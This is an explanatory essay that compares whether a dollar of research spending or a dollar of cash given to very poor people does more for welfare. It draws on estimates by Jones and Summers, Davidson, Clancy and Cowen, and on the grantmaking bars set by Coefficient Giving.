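# A dollar of consumption or a dollar of research: which does more for future welfare?

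## The choice and how the two dollars are compared

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products and methods. Economists credit it with much of the long rise in living standards, and a dollar of research can raise incomes for decades because discoveries remain useful long after they are made. Money can also go directly to people who spend it now, on food or a better roof. Governments choose between these uses when they set taxes and research budgets. Charitable donors have a wider choice because they can send cash to almost anyone in the world.

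A *consumption transfer* is money that a person can spend as they like, with no requirement to invest it. A *research dollar* is one more dollar of R&D spending of average quality. In the United States, according to *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022), about 63 cents of each R&D dollar goes to developing or improving particular products and processes, 20 cents to applied research with a practical aim, and 17 cents to basic research with no application in view.

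Which dollar does more good depends on two kinds of diminishing returns. An extra dollar of income adds less to a person's welfare the richer they are, and an extra dollar of research adds less progress the more research the world already does.

### Who receives the cash

The value of a dollar given for consumption depends most on the recipient's income, so a claim such as "research beats consumption" means little unless that income is specified.

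One starting point is $50,000 a year, the benchmark used by Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *Cost-Effectiveness*, this was roughly US output per person when the organisation adopted it. The world average is far lower. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), an analysis for Open Philanthropy, uses roughly $10,000 for average world consumption. World output per person, which also includes investment, was $13,631 in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*, a series of World Bank data.

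A person living on $500 a year is in extreme poverty. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) set the line at $3.00 per person per day, or about $1,095 a year, and the UN Statistics Division's *End poverty in all its forms everywhere* estimates that 808 million people, one in ten worldwide, are below it in 2025. The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to people this poor. GiveWell's evaluation, *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, puts the consumption of recipients in Rwanda at $533 a year each before they receive the money.

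That last number, like the poverty line, is in dollars adjusted for local prices, which are low in Rwanda. GiveWell counts a payment of $1,100 to a household of about four as $715 of purchasing power for each member, so a donor's dollar buys between two and three dollars' worth of goods there. Measured in the donor's dollars, such a family lives on closer to $200 a person than $500. Using $500 therefore probably understates how much a transferred dollar helps GiveDirectly's recipients, and Davidson also thinks the charity does somewhat better than that figure implies.

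### The price of a 10% rise

To compare people on different incomes, economists need a rule for turning money into welfare. A common and simple one is *logarithmic utility*, which assumes that a 10% rise in income adds the same welfare at any income. Raising someone's income by 10% for a year costs $50 if they live on $500 and $5,000 if they live on $50,000. The same $5,000 could give a hundred people on $500 a 10% rise each, which under logarithmic utility does a hundred times as much good.

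Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, sets out the formula that Coefficient Giving's staff use. If a person with income Y gains G, the gain is worth

50,000 × ln((Y + G) / Y)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the welfare from one dollar in the hands of someone on $50,000. One dollar to someone on $500 comes to 100 units. The value per dollar also falls within a single large gift. Giving $500 to someone on $500 doubles that person's income and is worth about 34,700 units, or 69 for each dollar.

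Logarithmic utility is one case of a more general rule. The *elasticity of marginal utility*, which economists write as η (eta), is the speed at which the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 1, which is logarithmic utility, a person with ten times the income gets a tenth as much from a dollar; at η = 2, the same person gets a hundredth. The choice of η makes an enormous difference to the value of a dollar at the bottom:

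| Yearly income | Cost of a 10% rise | Value of one dollar, η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |
| $500 | $50 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Hickman defends a value near 1 with two findings. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that people's ratings of their wellbeing rise roughly in line with the logarithm of income, and Raj Chetty inferred a figure near 1 from how workers respond to wage changes. The agreement between surveys and behaviour is somewhat reassuring, but both findings rest mainly on data from rich countries, so applying them to someone on $500 is an extrapolation.

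Research can be compared with cash on the same scale by adding up small gains. A 10% rise in income for one person does about as much good as a 0.01% rise for each of a thousand people. If a $1 million research programme raised the incomes of ten million people by 0.001% for ten years, someone on $10,000 would gain ten cents a year, too little to notice, but the total gain would equal a 10% rise for 10,000 people for one year. Given as cash, the same $1 million would fund 20,000 such rises for people on $500 a year, but only 1,000 for people on $10,000 and 200 for people on $50,000.

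So this imaginary programme does less good than cash given to the very poor, and more good than cash given to anyone else in the table. Its *break-even income* is the recipient's yearly income at which a transferred dollar and a research dollar do equal good. Here it is $1,000, because a 10% rise then costs $100 and the million dollars pays for exactly 10,000 such rises.

### What research returns, and to whom

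Research raises incomes by raising *productivity*, the output produced from given amounts of labour and capital. A bakery that used to make 100 loaves and now makes 102 with the same bakers and ovens is 2% more productive. The *productivity gap* is the percentage by which productivity exceeds what it would have been without the extra research. If a productivity index would have been 100 without that research and is 100.01 with it, the gap is 0.01%.

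Much of the gain from research goes to people who did not pay for it, a benefit economists call a *spillover*. Other firms copy an advance, as manufacturers copied Henry Ford's assembly line. Customers gain too, since someone who buys a faster computer presumably expects it to be worth more than its price. Jones and Summers also stress the gains to later inventors, which are the hardest to trace. The biotechnology industry, for example, builds on Mendel's work on inheritance, the discovery of the structure of DNA and Kary Mullis's method for copying DNA, and no one could say how much of its output is due to each. Research can also cause losses, as when a new product merely takes customers from an old one or rival firms pay to make the same discovery twice.

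The *social rate of return* is the yearly gain to the whole economy per dollar of research, expressed as a percentage. If a dollar of research adds 50 cents a year to national output, the rate is 50%. The private rate of return counts only the investor's gain.

Another distinction, between average and marginal returns, causes more trouble in practice. The *average return* is the benefit per dollar of all research spending, while the *marginal return* is the benefit of one more dollar. Matt Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, puts the average return at about $5.50 of economic benefit per dollar and the marginal return on US government research at $2 to $5.

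Clancy expects the marginal return to be lower than the average because funders probably back the most promising projects first. Growth economists build a similar decline into their equations, with one parameter (λ) for crowding among researchers in the same year and another (φ) for ideas getting harder to find over time. Jones and Summers are less sure that the gap is large. If funders cannot tell good projects from bad ones in advance, the next dollar buys much the same mixture as the last. They point to a prominent venture capital firm whose partners scored startups before investing, and the scores had almost no power to predict which ones would pay off. In either case, a choice about the next dollar depends on the marginal return. The average is much easier to calculate, which is partly why people so often quote it instead.

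### Gains that arrive later

Most of the benefits of cash come soon, while those of research are spread over a long time, so comparing the two requires a rate for weighing later benefits against earlier ones. Two different rates have similar names.

*Pure time preference*, or δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less because it comes later. Davidson sets it at 0.2% to allow for the chance that a catastrophe, such as human extinction, cuts the benefits off. At that rate, a gain fifty years away counts about 90% as much as the same gain today.

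The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which future dollars count for less. It combines δ with the effect of growing wealth, since a dollar does less for people who have become richer. The standard formula is r = δ + ηg, where g is the yearly growth of income per person. With δ at 0.2%, η at 1 and growth at 1.8%, r is 2%. Governments often use higher rates. Jones and Summers cite 3.5% for the United Kingdom and 7% for the United States. A payment of $100 that arrives in thirty years is worth about $36 today at the British rate and $13 at the American one.

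Under logarithmic utility, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich descendant as to a poor ancestor, so an analyst who measures gains in percentages should discount them by δ alone. Discounting them by r would adjust twice for future people being richer.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about research and cash often run together three questions that can have different answers.

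When economists ask whether a country spends too little on research, they compare research with consumption by the country's own taxpayers and shareholders, most of them well off by world standards. The country spends too little if one more dollar of research returns more than a dollar's worth of benefit. There is good reason to expect this, because a firm weighs its costs against the gains it can capture and has no reason to count the benefits to others. Clancy, who favours more public spending, notes that about a third of US government R&D is basic research, against 7% of private R&D. Jones and Summers, who estimate an average return of about $4 to over $20 per dollar, also think the country should do more. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, find large social returns to American public research outside defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research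 Agenda* warns that estimates differ widely with the method and the data. Still, these economists disagree mostly about how far the return exceeds a dollar, and much less about whether it does.

Research has to do more good to justify a donor's dollar, because the donor could instead put that dollar to the best use anywhere. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) recommends comparing the next grant in each field with the next grant in every other, and shifting money until their expected benefits are about equal. The imaginary research programme above does fifty times as much good as leaving the money with people on $50,000, but only half as much as giving it to people on $500. Davidson's comparison of actual R&D with cash has the same structure and also favoured the poorest recipients. Cash to the poorest isn't necessarily the donor's best option, however. In July 2026 Coefficient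 Giving lowered its minimum for global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar to about 1,000 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), while cash to someone on $500 produces 100 units per dollar.

How much the present owes the future is a moral question that measuring the returns to research cannot settle. Two people can agree that a research dollar will add $10 to incomes over the next century and still disagree about whether to spend it, because one counts a great-grandchild's welfare in full and the other does not. Coefficient Giving thinks there is no one "correct" way to weigh future welfare. Davidson holds that improving someone's life matters equally whether that person lives now or in 500 years, but that a dollar is worth more today because people today are poorer. Someone who accepts both claims could still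 prefer giving the dollar to a family living on $500 a year over spending it on research.

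## The case for research: a small cost that raises incomes for generations

When a family spends a cash gift on food, the food feeds that family once, but any number of people can use the same idea at the same time without using it up. Jones and Summers give the example of calculus. Mathematicians had to work it out only once, in the seventeenth century, and engineers have relied on it ever since.

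The gains from an idea can last after the idea goes out of date. Suppose a new program makes office workers 2% more productive, and five years later a better program replaces it and brings the total gain to 5%. The workers keep the 2% gain from the first program and the second has to add only the remaining three points, so the two research budgets together produce a lasting 5% gain.

### Why markets underfund research

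The same property limits what a firm earns from the research it pays for. Clancy notes that patents and similar protections work badly for some kinds of research, so a firm often cannot keep rivals from using what it finds. It therefore turns down projects that would return several times their cost if it could charge everyone who benefited. One study that Jones and Summers single out used changes in tax rules to isolate the effect of research spending, and estimated a private return of 21% and a social return of 55%.

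Markets fund research well when the buyers are rich and the product is easy to sell. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving cite weight-loss drugs as a recent example (*Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*). They say markets underfunded solar power in the early 2000s and are underfunding advanced geothermal energy now, because early work in these fields helps the whole industry but earns its funder little. Firms also invested too little in mRNA vaccines, even counting only the benefit to rich countries. Counting the benefit to poor countries as well makes the shortfall much larger.

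Basic research is the extreme case, because almost all its economic value comes through later inventions. Satellite navigation, for example, depends on general relativity, but Einstein had no way to charge for that use of his theory.

Governments can recover more of the gains from research than firms can because they tax everyone who benefits. Clancy calculates that if an extra dollar of public research yields $2 to $5 of growth, and federal taxes take about 17% of output, the US Treasury gets back 34 to 87 cents. But a government has little reason to consider gains abroad, and voters seldom connect a new product with a grant made decades earlier. US federal research spending fell from about 1% of GDP in 1990 to 0.6% in 2022.

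### Stopping research for a year

Because spillovers are so hard to trace, economists often study particular projects instead, and their results depend on which ones they pick. In NBER's *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, Benjamin Jones explains that this choice can mislead in either direction, since enthusiasts pick mRNA vaccines and sceptics pick Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that failed after the US government guaranteed $535 million of its loans.

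Jones and Summers avoid the choice by looking at the whole economy. National research spending includes failed and duplicated work, and national growth includes every spillover but not sales that one firm merely took from another.

They then imagine that a country does no research for one year and afterwards resumes the same projects. It makes the same discoveries in the same order, so it reaches each level of productivity one year later than it otherwise would have.

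Suppose a country has an income of $100 per person, spends $2.70 of that on research and grows by 1.8% a year. If it skips a year of research, income per person the following year is $1.80 lower than it would have been. The loss then grows with the economy, by 1.8% a year, forever. At a discount rate of 5%, these losses are worth 1.80 / (0.05 − 0.018), or $56.25, today.

The country also saves $2.70 in the year it skips, and it spends slightly less in every later year because its research budget stays a year behind. Those savings are worth 2.70 × 0.05 / (0.05 − 0.018), or $4.22. Dividing $56.25 by $4.22 gives 13.3.

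The general version uses y for income per person, x for research spending per person, g for growth and r for the discount rate:

- value of the lost income = y × g / (r − g)
- value of the saved spending = x × r / (r − g)

When one is divided by the other, the (r − g) terms cancel and leave

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

The country spends 2.7% of one year's income on research and is 1.8% richer in every later year. At a 5% discount rate, that permanent gain is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average return of $13.30 in present value per dollar of research, a figure that falls as the discount rate rises. The social rate of return is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67% a year.

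A great attraction of the calculation is that it needs no theory of how researchers find ideas. Jones and Summers do not have to know whether one discovery makes the next easier or harder, because the imaginary country makes every discovery anyway. They do assume that growth in income per person comes entirely from research and that this growth arrives immediately. Neither assumption is quite true, so they test how much relaxing them changes the answer.

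### Corrections to the $13.30

Studies of firms find that a product usually reaches the market one to five years after the research behind it, while basic research takes closer to twenty years to affect productivity. Jones and Summers weight each kind of research by its share of spending and get an average delay of 6.5 years, which lowers the return to $9.60. They call a ten-year delay conservative and a twenty-year delay extremely conservative.

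Part of growth comes from giving each worker more equipment. If better ideas are useful without that equipment, the two contribute separately and research deserves about two-thirds of the credit. If an idea is useless until someone builds it into a machine, as with a new microprocessor design, the cost of the machines should be added to the cost of the research. Net private investment in the US has averaged 4.0% of GDP, which raises the total cost from 2.7% to 6.7%. A fuller estimate of the capital needed to keep up with growth is 6.3% of GDP, for a total of 9.0%.

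| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Gains arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Gains arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Research gets two-thirds of the credit | $8.9 |
| Cost includes net private investment | $5.3 |
| Cost includes all the added capital | $4.0 |

The last two rows give the return on a dollar spread across research and machines, not on research alone. A donor or government that pays only for research leaves the machines to private investors. In the harshest case, each research dollar needs about $2.33 of new capital, and simply subtracting that from the $13.30 still leaves about $11 per research dollar.

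Some corrections can also apply together. With two-thirds credit, a ten-year delay gives $5.40 and a twenty-year delay gives $3.30, a little under the $4 that Jones and Summers treat as a practical minimum.

Some productivity gains cost nothing, because workers sometimes improve a process just by repeating it. The standard example is a Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where productivity rose with no apparent investment. Jones and Summers cannot say how common this is, and suggest that readers scale the return by the share of growth they think depends on spending. If half of growth needs no spending, the return falls from $4.00 to $2.00, which is still a gain.

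Other corrections raise the return. GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer, and American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018. Excluding health research, which is 20% of the total, from the cost gives a return of $16.70 per dollar on the rest. Counting longer life as a benefit instead gives between $15.80 and $31.90, a range that Jones and Summers call especially speculative.

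Official statistics also tend to miss improvements in quality. If a new phone costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, a price index may record no change, which makes measured real growth too low. Correcting for an estimated error of 0.65 percentage points a year raises the return to $18.10.

American research also helps foreigners, and Americans benefit from foreign research. The same calculation gives $17.60 for the G-7, a group of seven large rich economies, and $31.80 for the 35 members of the OECD, most of which are rich. The OECD figure deserves little weight because it relies on growth of 3.5% a year since 2000, about twice the long-run American rate, and some of that growth presumably came from poorer members adopting existing technology.

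Jones and Summers estimate an average return of about $5 per dollar spent, which they consider conservative, or $10 to $20 with reasonable allowances for health and prices. Clancy gets $5.50 from the same formula, counting both research and private investment as costs, then doubles it to $11 to allow for health and other benefits outside GDP.

Clancy also ran the formula on successive fifteen-year periods. The return fell from nearly $8 in 1998 to about $4.25 recently, mainly because growth slowed. This is only suggestive, since the benefits of research arrive late, but it casts doubt on whether a long-run average applies to research done today.

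### From the average dollar to the next one

Everything so far concerns the average dollar spent on research, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would do. Jones and Summers use two models of growth to connect the average return to the return on the next dollar.

In the older model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers doubles growth, so the next dollar does exactly as well as the average dollar. The data do not fit this model well, because research effort has risen for decades while growth has stayed roughly constant. The newer model therefore adds crowding (λ) and idea difficulty (φ), and the return on the next dollar becomes

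marginal return = average return × λ / (1 + (λ − φ) × g / r)

History does not fix both parameters. It fixes a relation between them, because crowding and harder ideas are rival explanations of the same fact. Jones and Summers assume that research effort grows by 2% a year and work out the λ that goes with each φ:

| Idea difficulty (φ) | Crowding (λ) | Progress in a year if effort doubles | Return on the next dollar |
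|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.58 | 3.0 times | $11.4 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.9 times | $9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 times | $6.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.2 times | $3.7 |

Oddly, the return is highest in the top row, where ideas get harder to find fastest. Crowding explains none of the slowdown in that row, so an extra researcher is very productive today. But the row is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling research effort triples progress, while duplicated work should reduce the gain from adding researchers. If doubling effort can at most double progress, the formula gives a return of no more than about $9.50.

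The result also depends on the 2%, which is roughly the growth rate of the American workforce. Davidson cites data in which the number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year from 1930. Using 4.3% instead, with Davidson's value of 0.75 for λ, the same formula gives about $6.40.

A shortage of good researchers could also lower the return on research. Jones and Summers doubt that the US has run out of them, because many talented children never meet a researcher and immigration could bring in more scientists. Drawing on either group would take years, though, so a donor who offers more grants next spring will mostly be competing for existing scientists.

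### Cowen's argument for putting growth first

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader case in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain, and that this should usually take priority over other social goals.

The argument starts from compounding. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Cowen points out that South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s. Hughes (2018), in *Stubborn Attachments a Review*, relates a hypothetical from Cowen's book. If the American economy had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was that year. One percentage point a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3 over 120 years.

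Cowen defends the rest of the case at length in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). The case's main moral premise is that people's wellbeing should not count for less because they live later, just as it does not count for less because they live far away.

Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Growth helps with this problem, because Cowen thinks it matters less when the difference in living standards is large enough. In his view, a society with three to five times the living standard of another is better, and migrants' choices show that they prefer it.

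A related worry is that every act has unpredictable effects. Stopping at a traffic light changes when people get home, and so which children they conceive, and perhaps the course of history. Cowen answers that we should pursue a goal whose expected benefit is large even compared with these unpredictable effects, and higher growth is the obvious candidate.

Cowen holds that some acts are wrong even if they would speed up growth, and he does not count growth that ends in collapse. His measure of wealth, which he calls "wealth plus", includes leisure and the environment. Within those limits, he considers growth "more important than redistributing income", partly because poor countries share in it. China and India, for example, grew by using technology from rich countries and selling goods to them.

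Parts of this case have wide support. In *Economic Growth Isn’t Just Ethical. It’s Sublime* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Eli Dourado finds it strange that so many ethicists have ignored growth. *How Liberals Can Be Wrong on Growth but Right on Policy* (Cato Unbound, 2019), written from the political left, also accepts the point about compounding.

Still, the Mexican example is limited evidence about the value of a research dollar, because it concerns a growth rate that stays lower for 120 years. In Jones and Summers's thought experiment, by contrast, skipping one year of research leaves incomes permanently 1.8% lower. The two arguments fit together if growth is proportional to research. Losing one percentage point of growth out of 1.8 would then mean giving up about 55% of all research every year, which would save roughly 1.5% of GDP. Cowen is surely right that saving this much each year and ending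 up a third as rich would be a terrible bargain. But this is a case for sustained effort by a whole country, and the growth Cowen describes can also come from better institutions or more investment, without any research.

Cowen says in the interview that the argument is weakest if civilisation is likely to end soon or slide backwards, because there would then be no long future for growth to improve. But he argues that a decent chance of progress is enough, since the good outcomes account for most of the expected value.

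People in Progress Studies, a movement of writers and researchers who want to understand and speed up progress, also argue that particular rules and institutions slow innovation and could be changed. Berger and Oehlsen, who fund some of this work, mention limits on housing that keep people out of the most productive cities, and ethics reviews that delay low-risk studies by months. Some in the movement think faster innovation should be the world's top priority.

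If they are right about the obstacles, some dollars do far more than an average research dollar. Clancy gives the example of research into how to do research. If each dollar of it produced $5.50 worth of extra research, and each of those dollars produced $5.50 of growth, the original dollar would produce $30.25 of growth. Nobody has measured that return, but the example shows why a donor interested in research might prefer to pay for advocacy on visas, say, over another laboratory grant.

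### Whose dollars?

The first reply is that the $13.30 calculation doesn't account for who gets the money. Jones and Summers add up American incomes and count a dollar the same whether it goes to a surgeon or a cleaner.

This is a fairly small problem for a government choosing between research and lower taxes, because broadly the same people pay and gain. In that case, a return of $13.30, or even $4, is a strong argument for research.

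The cost is large for a donor who could send the money abroad. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. If the gains from research go to people on about $50,000, a return of $13.30 is worth only 13.3 times as much as a dollar given to one of them. Research and cash then do equal good when the person receiving the cash has an income of $50,000 / 13.3, or about $3,750. That break-even income would be $12,500 at a return of $4 and $2,500 at a return of $20. On these figures, research does more good than cash given to almost anyone in a rich country, but less than cash given to the very poor.

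That comparison undercounts the benefits of research because it leaves out everyone in poor countries who gains from American discoveries. Their gains look tiny in dollars, so Davidson instead counts percentage gains across the whole world, and also changes the discount rate and the share of growth credited to research. The result is 45 units per dollar, which puts the break-even income at about $1,100. It depends on a guess that a 10% rise in productivity in the leading economies eventually brings a 7% rise worldwide, a figure Davidson describes as arbitrary.

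## The case for cash to the poorest: the same dollar buys more welfare

Davidson reached the figure of 45 units in what is probably the fullest direct comparison of research with cash. He wrote it in 2022 to help Open Philanthropy decide what to fund, and it starts from a simplified example in which the two do equally well.

### A tie at $500 a year

The world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D, and productivity in the leading economies grows by about 1% a year. If a donor added $20 billion to that spending for one year, research would rise by 1%, productivity would grow by 1.01% that year instead of 1%, and everyone's income would stay 0.01% higher from then on. Davidson counts this gain for 8 billion people over 50 years and ignores later gains, as a rough substitute for discounting.

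That makes 400 billion gains, each worth 0.01% of one person's income for one year. Under logarithmic utility, a thousand of these equal one 10% rise, so the $20 billion does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for a year. Cash does the same amount of good, because a 10% rise costs $50 for someone living on $500 a year, and $20 billion pays for 400 million such rises.

The research gives someone on the world average income of about $10,000 an extra $1 a year. Over 50 years, 8 billion people gain $400 billion, or $20 for every dollar spent on research. Research needs that return just to match cash, because the average person who gains from it is twenty times richer than the person who gets the cash.

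### Making the example realistic

Davidson then replaces the 50-year limit with a discount of 0.2% a year on future welfare. If the 0.01% gain lasted forever, this change alone would make research ten times as good, because a steady benefit would be worth 500 years of benefits (1 / 0.002) instead of 50.

But the gain fades because ideas get harder to find. An extra researcher this year finds something that someone else would have found later. That later researcher moves on to a harder problem and makes less progress, so the productivity gap between the worlds with and without the extra research gradually shrinks. Davidson assumes that each time productivity doubles, the next idea becomes about five times as hard to find. The figure comes from a study of American data for 1930 to 2015 by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The gap shrinks at the same pace, so a gap of 0.01% falls to about 0.002%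 by the time productivity has doubled. Most of the benefit therefore arrives in the first hundred years, even though the discount rate is so low.

Davidson also makes two smaller changes, which have opposite effects. He uses UN projections in which the world's population rises to around 11 billion by 2100 and then stays there, so more people benefit. He also allows for crowding among researchers, which means an extra dollar produces only 75% as much progress as the average dollar. He knows of no data that settle this figure, and thinks anything from 40% to 100% could be right.

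With these four changes, a research dollar in Davidson's simulation is worth 21 times as much as a dollar to someone on the world average income. A dollar is worth five units at that income, so research comes to 105 units. The toy example gave 100, so the four changes almost cancel out. Research falls behind cash only because of three multipliers that Davidson applies afterwards.

One is the 0.7 for technology that never spreads, such as American farm research that is useless in other climates.

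The largest cut comes from giving research only 40% of the credit for productivity growth. Davidson attributes a quarter of growth to better use of people's talents, following an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues. He gives R&D 55% of the remaining three-quarters, or about 40% of the total, because R&D made up 55% of firms' innovation spending in a Eurostat survey of 28 countries. The rest of that spending went on things like new equipment and software. A cruder method also gives about 40%, since American R&D is 2.7% of GDP and net investment is 4.0%. Davidson gives learning by doing no credit, on the grounds that workers would eventually run out of improvements to make if nobody invented new processes.

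The third multiplier, 1.5, favors research. Suppose someone invents a drug like caffeine that makes everyone slightly better at their jobs. People then produce better haircuts and tastier food, but also more tools, which raise output again. Capital earns about 35% of income, so in growth theory the initial gain is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.5.

The multipliers come to 0.42 together, which gives 44 when multiplied by 105. Davidson gets 45 because of rounding. (His list of assumptions at one point gives research's share of the credit as 0.5, but his calculation uses 0.4. Using 0.5 would give about 55.) On this estimate, $110 of research does as much good as raising one person's income by 10% for a year. The same $110 would raise the income of someone living on $500 a year by 22%.

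| Use of $20 billion | 10% rises for one year, or their equivalent | Units per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to people on $500 a year | 400 million | 100 |
| Research | 180 million | 45 |
| Cash to people on $10,000 a year | 20 million | 5 |
| Cash to people on $50,000 a year | 4 million | 1 |
| Grants that just met Open Philanthropy's minimum in 2022 | 4 billion | 1,000 |

### How easily the ranking could change

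In *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) could readily imagine being wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. A factor of three gives a range of about 15 to 135 units, which includes the value of giving cash to people living on $500 a year.

Research would have to be 2.2 times as good as Davidson estimated to tie with that cash. Many reviewers wanted to raise his estimate. Some credited research with at least half of productivity growth, and some expected every advance in the leading economies to reach the whole world eventually. Accepting both points, with the credit at half, brings research to about 80 units, which is still less than the cash. Davidson also suspects that Bloom's data overstate how fast the number of researchers has grown, and correcting that could raise the estimate by up to 50%. With the full 50%, research would reach nearly 120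 units and edge ahead.

The ranking is safer if the cash goes to the people GiveDirectly reaches. In the donor's dollars, they live on closer to $200 a year than $500. At $200, a dollar is worth 250 units, more than twice even the 120.

Several of Davidson's choices also favour research. He counts the benefits of research for centuries but the benefits of cash for a single year, although some families invest part of the money and earn more later. Open Philanthropy usually counted only near-term benefits in its other estimates, and he warns that this gives research an unfair advantage in comparisons with them. He also assumes that research raises rich and poor people's incomes by the same percentage, and that extra funding brings in extra researchers.

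Davidson leaves out the delay before research pays off. With future welfare discounted at 0.2% a year, even the 20-year wait for basic research reduces the benefit by only 4%, so the omission hardly matters here. At 2% a year, the wait would reduce the benefit by a third.

The harm that research can do is a much more serious omission. Experiments that make a virus deadlier or more infectious, for instance, raise the chance of a pandemic. Davidson thinks counting such dangers could reverse his conclusion, and that acting on the estimate without considering them would be a mistake. He also leaves out the possibility that research will prove far more valuable than in the past, for example by hastening a technology that speeds up research itself.

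Davidson thinks research was a far better use of money in the past, so none of this contradicts the historical case for growth. In 1800 the world had a billion people, of whom he supposes a million could have been researchers. He assumes that one more year of research by one person would have brought the whole modern economy forward by a millionth of a year. Average income has since gone from about $700 to $9,600, which takes about 27 rises of 10%. Bringing a billion people to that income a millionth of a year sooner is worth 27,000 such rises, each for one person for one year, or about 7,100 after allowances for duplicated work, credit and spread. He puts a year of one person's research today at about 70. The hundredfold difference is very rough, and it depends on the idea that early research led to much more research later, an effect he considers less important now. Still, anyone who cites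 the Industrial Revolution as proof that the next research dollar beats cash has to explain why the returns would have held up.

### What it takes to clear the bar

Open Philanthropy had better options than either average research or cash. It says it expected 100 units per dollar from its grants until 2019, because it estimated that incomes in rich countries were roughly 100 times those of GiveDirectly's recipients. It then raised the bar to about 1,000, its estimate of what GiveWell's top charities could do with more money. The bar rose to about 2,100 in 2023 and was about 2,000 in Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

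The July 2026 cut returned the bar to about 1,000 units, or $100 per year of healthy life gained for a health programme. Coefficient Giving made the cut because it expects much more money for such work in the coming years, and a funder with more to spend has to accept less cost-effective grants. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) has since announced a further large increase in funding, so the bar may well move again.

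The funder's bar is 1,000, and the average research dollar reaches 4.5% of it. A project has to be 22 times as good as the average to qualify.

Choosing research projects well probably isn't enough on its own to reach the bar. In the discussion of *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good efficiently, a reader suggested that research aimed at growth could be many times better than the average. Davidson agreed that a funder could beat the average this way, but he would be surprised if anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year could consistently beat it by more than five times. Five times 45 is 225 units, which is well ahead of cash at $500 a year but less than a quarter of the bar.

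Persuading other people to pay for research can do better. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 1% chance of adding $2.5 billion to the American research budget. On average it adds $25 million, or $25 for each dollar the donor spends. Each dollar added yields 45 units as research, about 44 more than if taxpayers had kept it, so the campaign yields 25 × 44, or about 1,100, units per dollar. But if the government took the $2.5 billion from cash aid to people living on $500 a year, each dollar moved would lose 55 units, and the campaign would do harm.

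Davidson's example is lobbying for more skilled-worker visas, which could add researchers without the donor paying them. He expected some efforts of this kind to meet the bar, partly because of unpublished work by his colleagues. He also doubted that his disagreement with Progress Studies was as large as it looked, since a dollar of research does far more good than a typical dollar of government spending in a rich country.

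Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since acted on that view. Berger and Oehlsen maintain that the best individual projects, and efforts such as advocacy for public research budgets, are above the bar. In 2025 the organization cited Davidson's and Clancy's calculations when it launched the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund to speed up growth. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* lists clinical trials, housing and energy among the fund's fields.

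Estimates above the bar usually come from multiplying several guesses. On its page about cost-effectiveness, Coefficient Giving describes a $350,000 grant for a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. For the grant to work, official bodies have to validate the scanner, regulators in countries with a lead problem have to use it, and paint makers have to remove the lead as a result. Staff estimated the chance of each step and concluded that the project would cut the world's lead burden by 0.16% on average. That is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 6,500 units per dollar. If each of the three guesses were 50% too high, the true figure would be about 1,900. The grant would still clear the bar, but a grant estimated at 3,000 with the same errors would not.

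Errors of that size are quite likely. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. Their estimates nearly agreed for GiveWell's grants, which mostly fund health programmes with strong evidence. For Coefficient Giving's grants, many of them in policy and research, its estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth, and Coefficient Giving now gives both equal weight. A campaign that it rates at 1,000 units would be worth about 330 by GiveWell's method, which is still better than cash.

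### Research on the problems of the poorest

A donor can aim research at the diseases and farms of people on very low incomes rather than at growth in richer countries. Clancy and Fry argue in *Funding R&D in Developing Countries* that research aimed at the poor may be even more productive than research in the United States, where they estimate the next public dollar returns $2 to $5.

They give two reasons. The first is that diseases, soils and social systems differ between countries, so a discovery made in a rich country may be no use in a poor one. The same worry led Davidson to his 0.7, but here it counts in favour of research. The second is that researchers have done less work on neglected diseases and tropical farming, so the next discovery may take less specialised knowledge.

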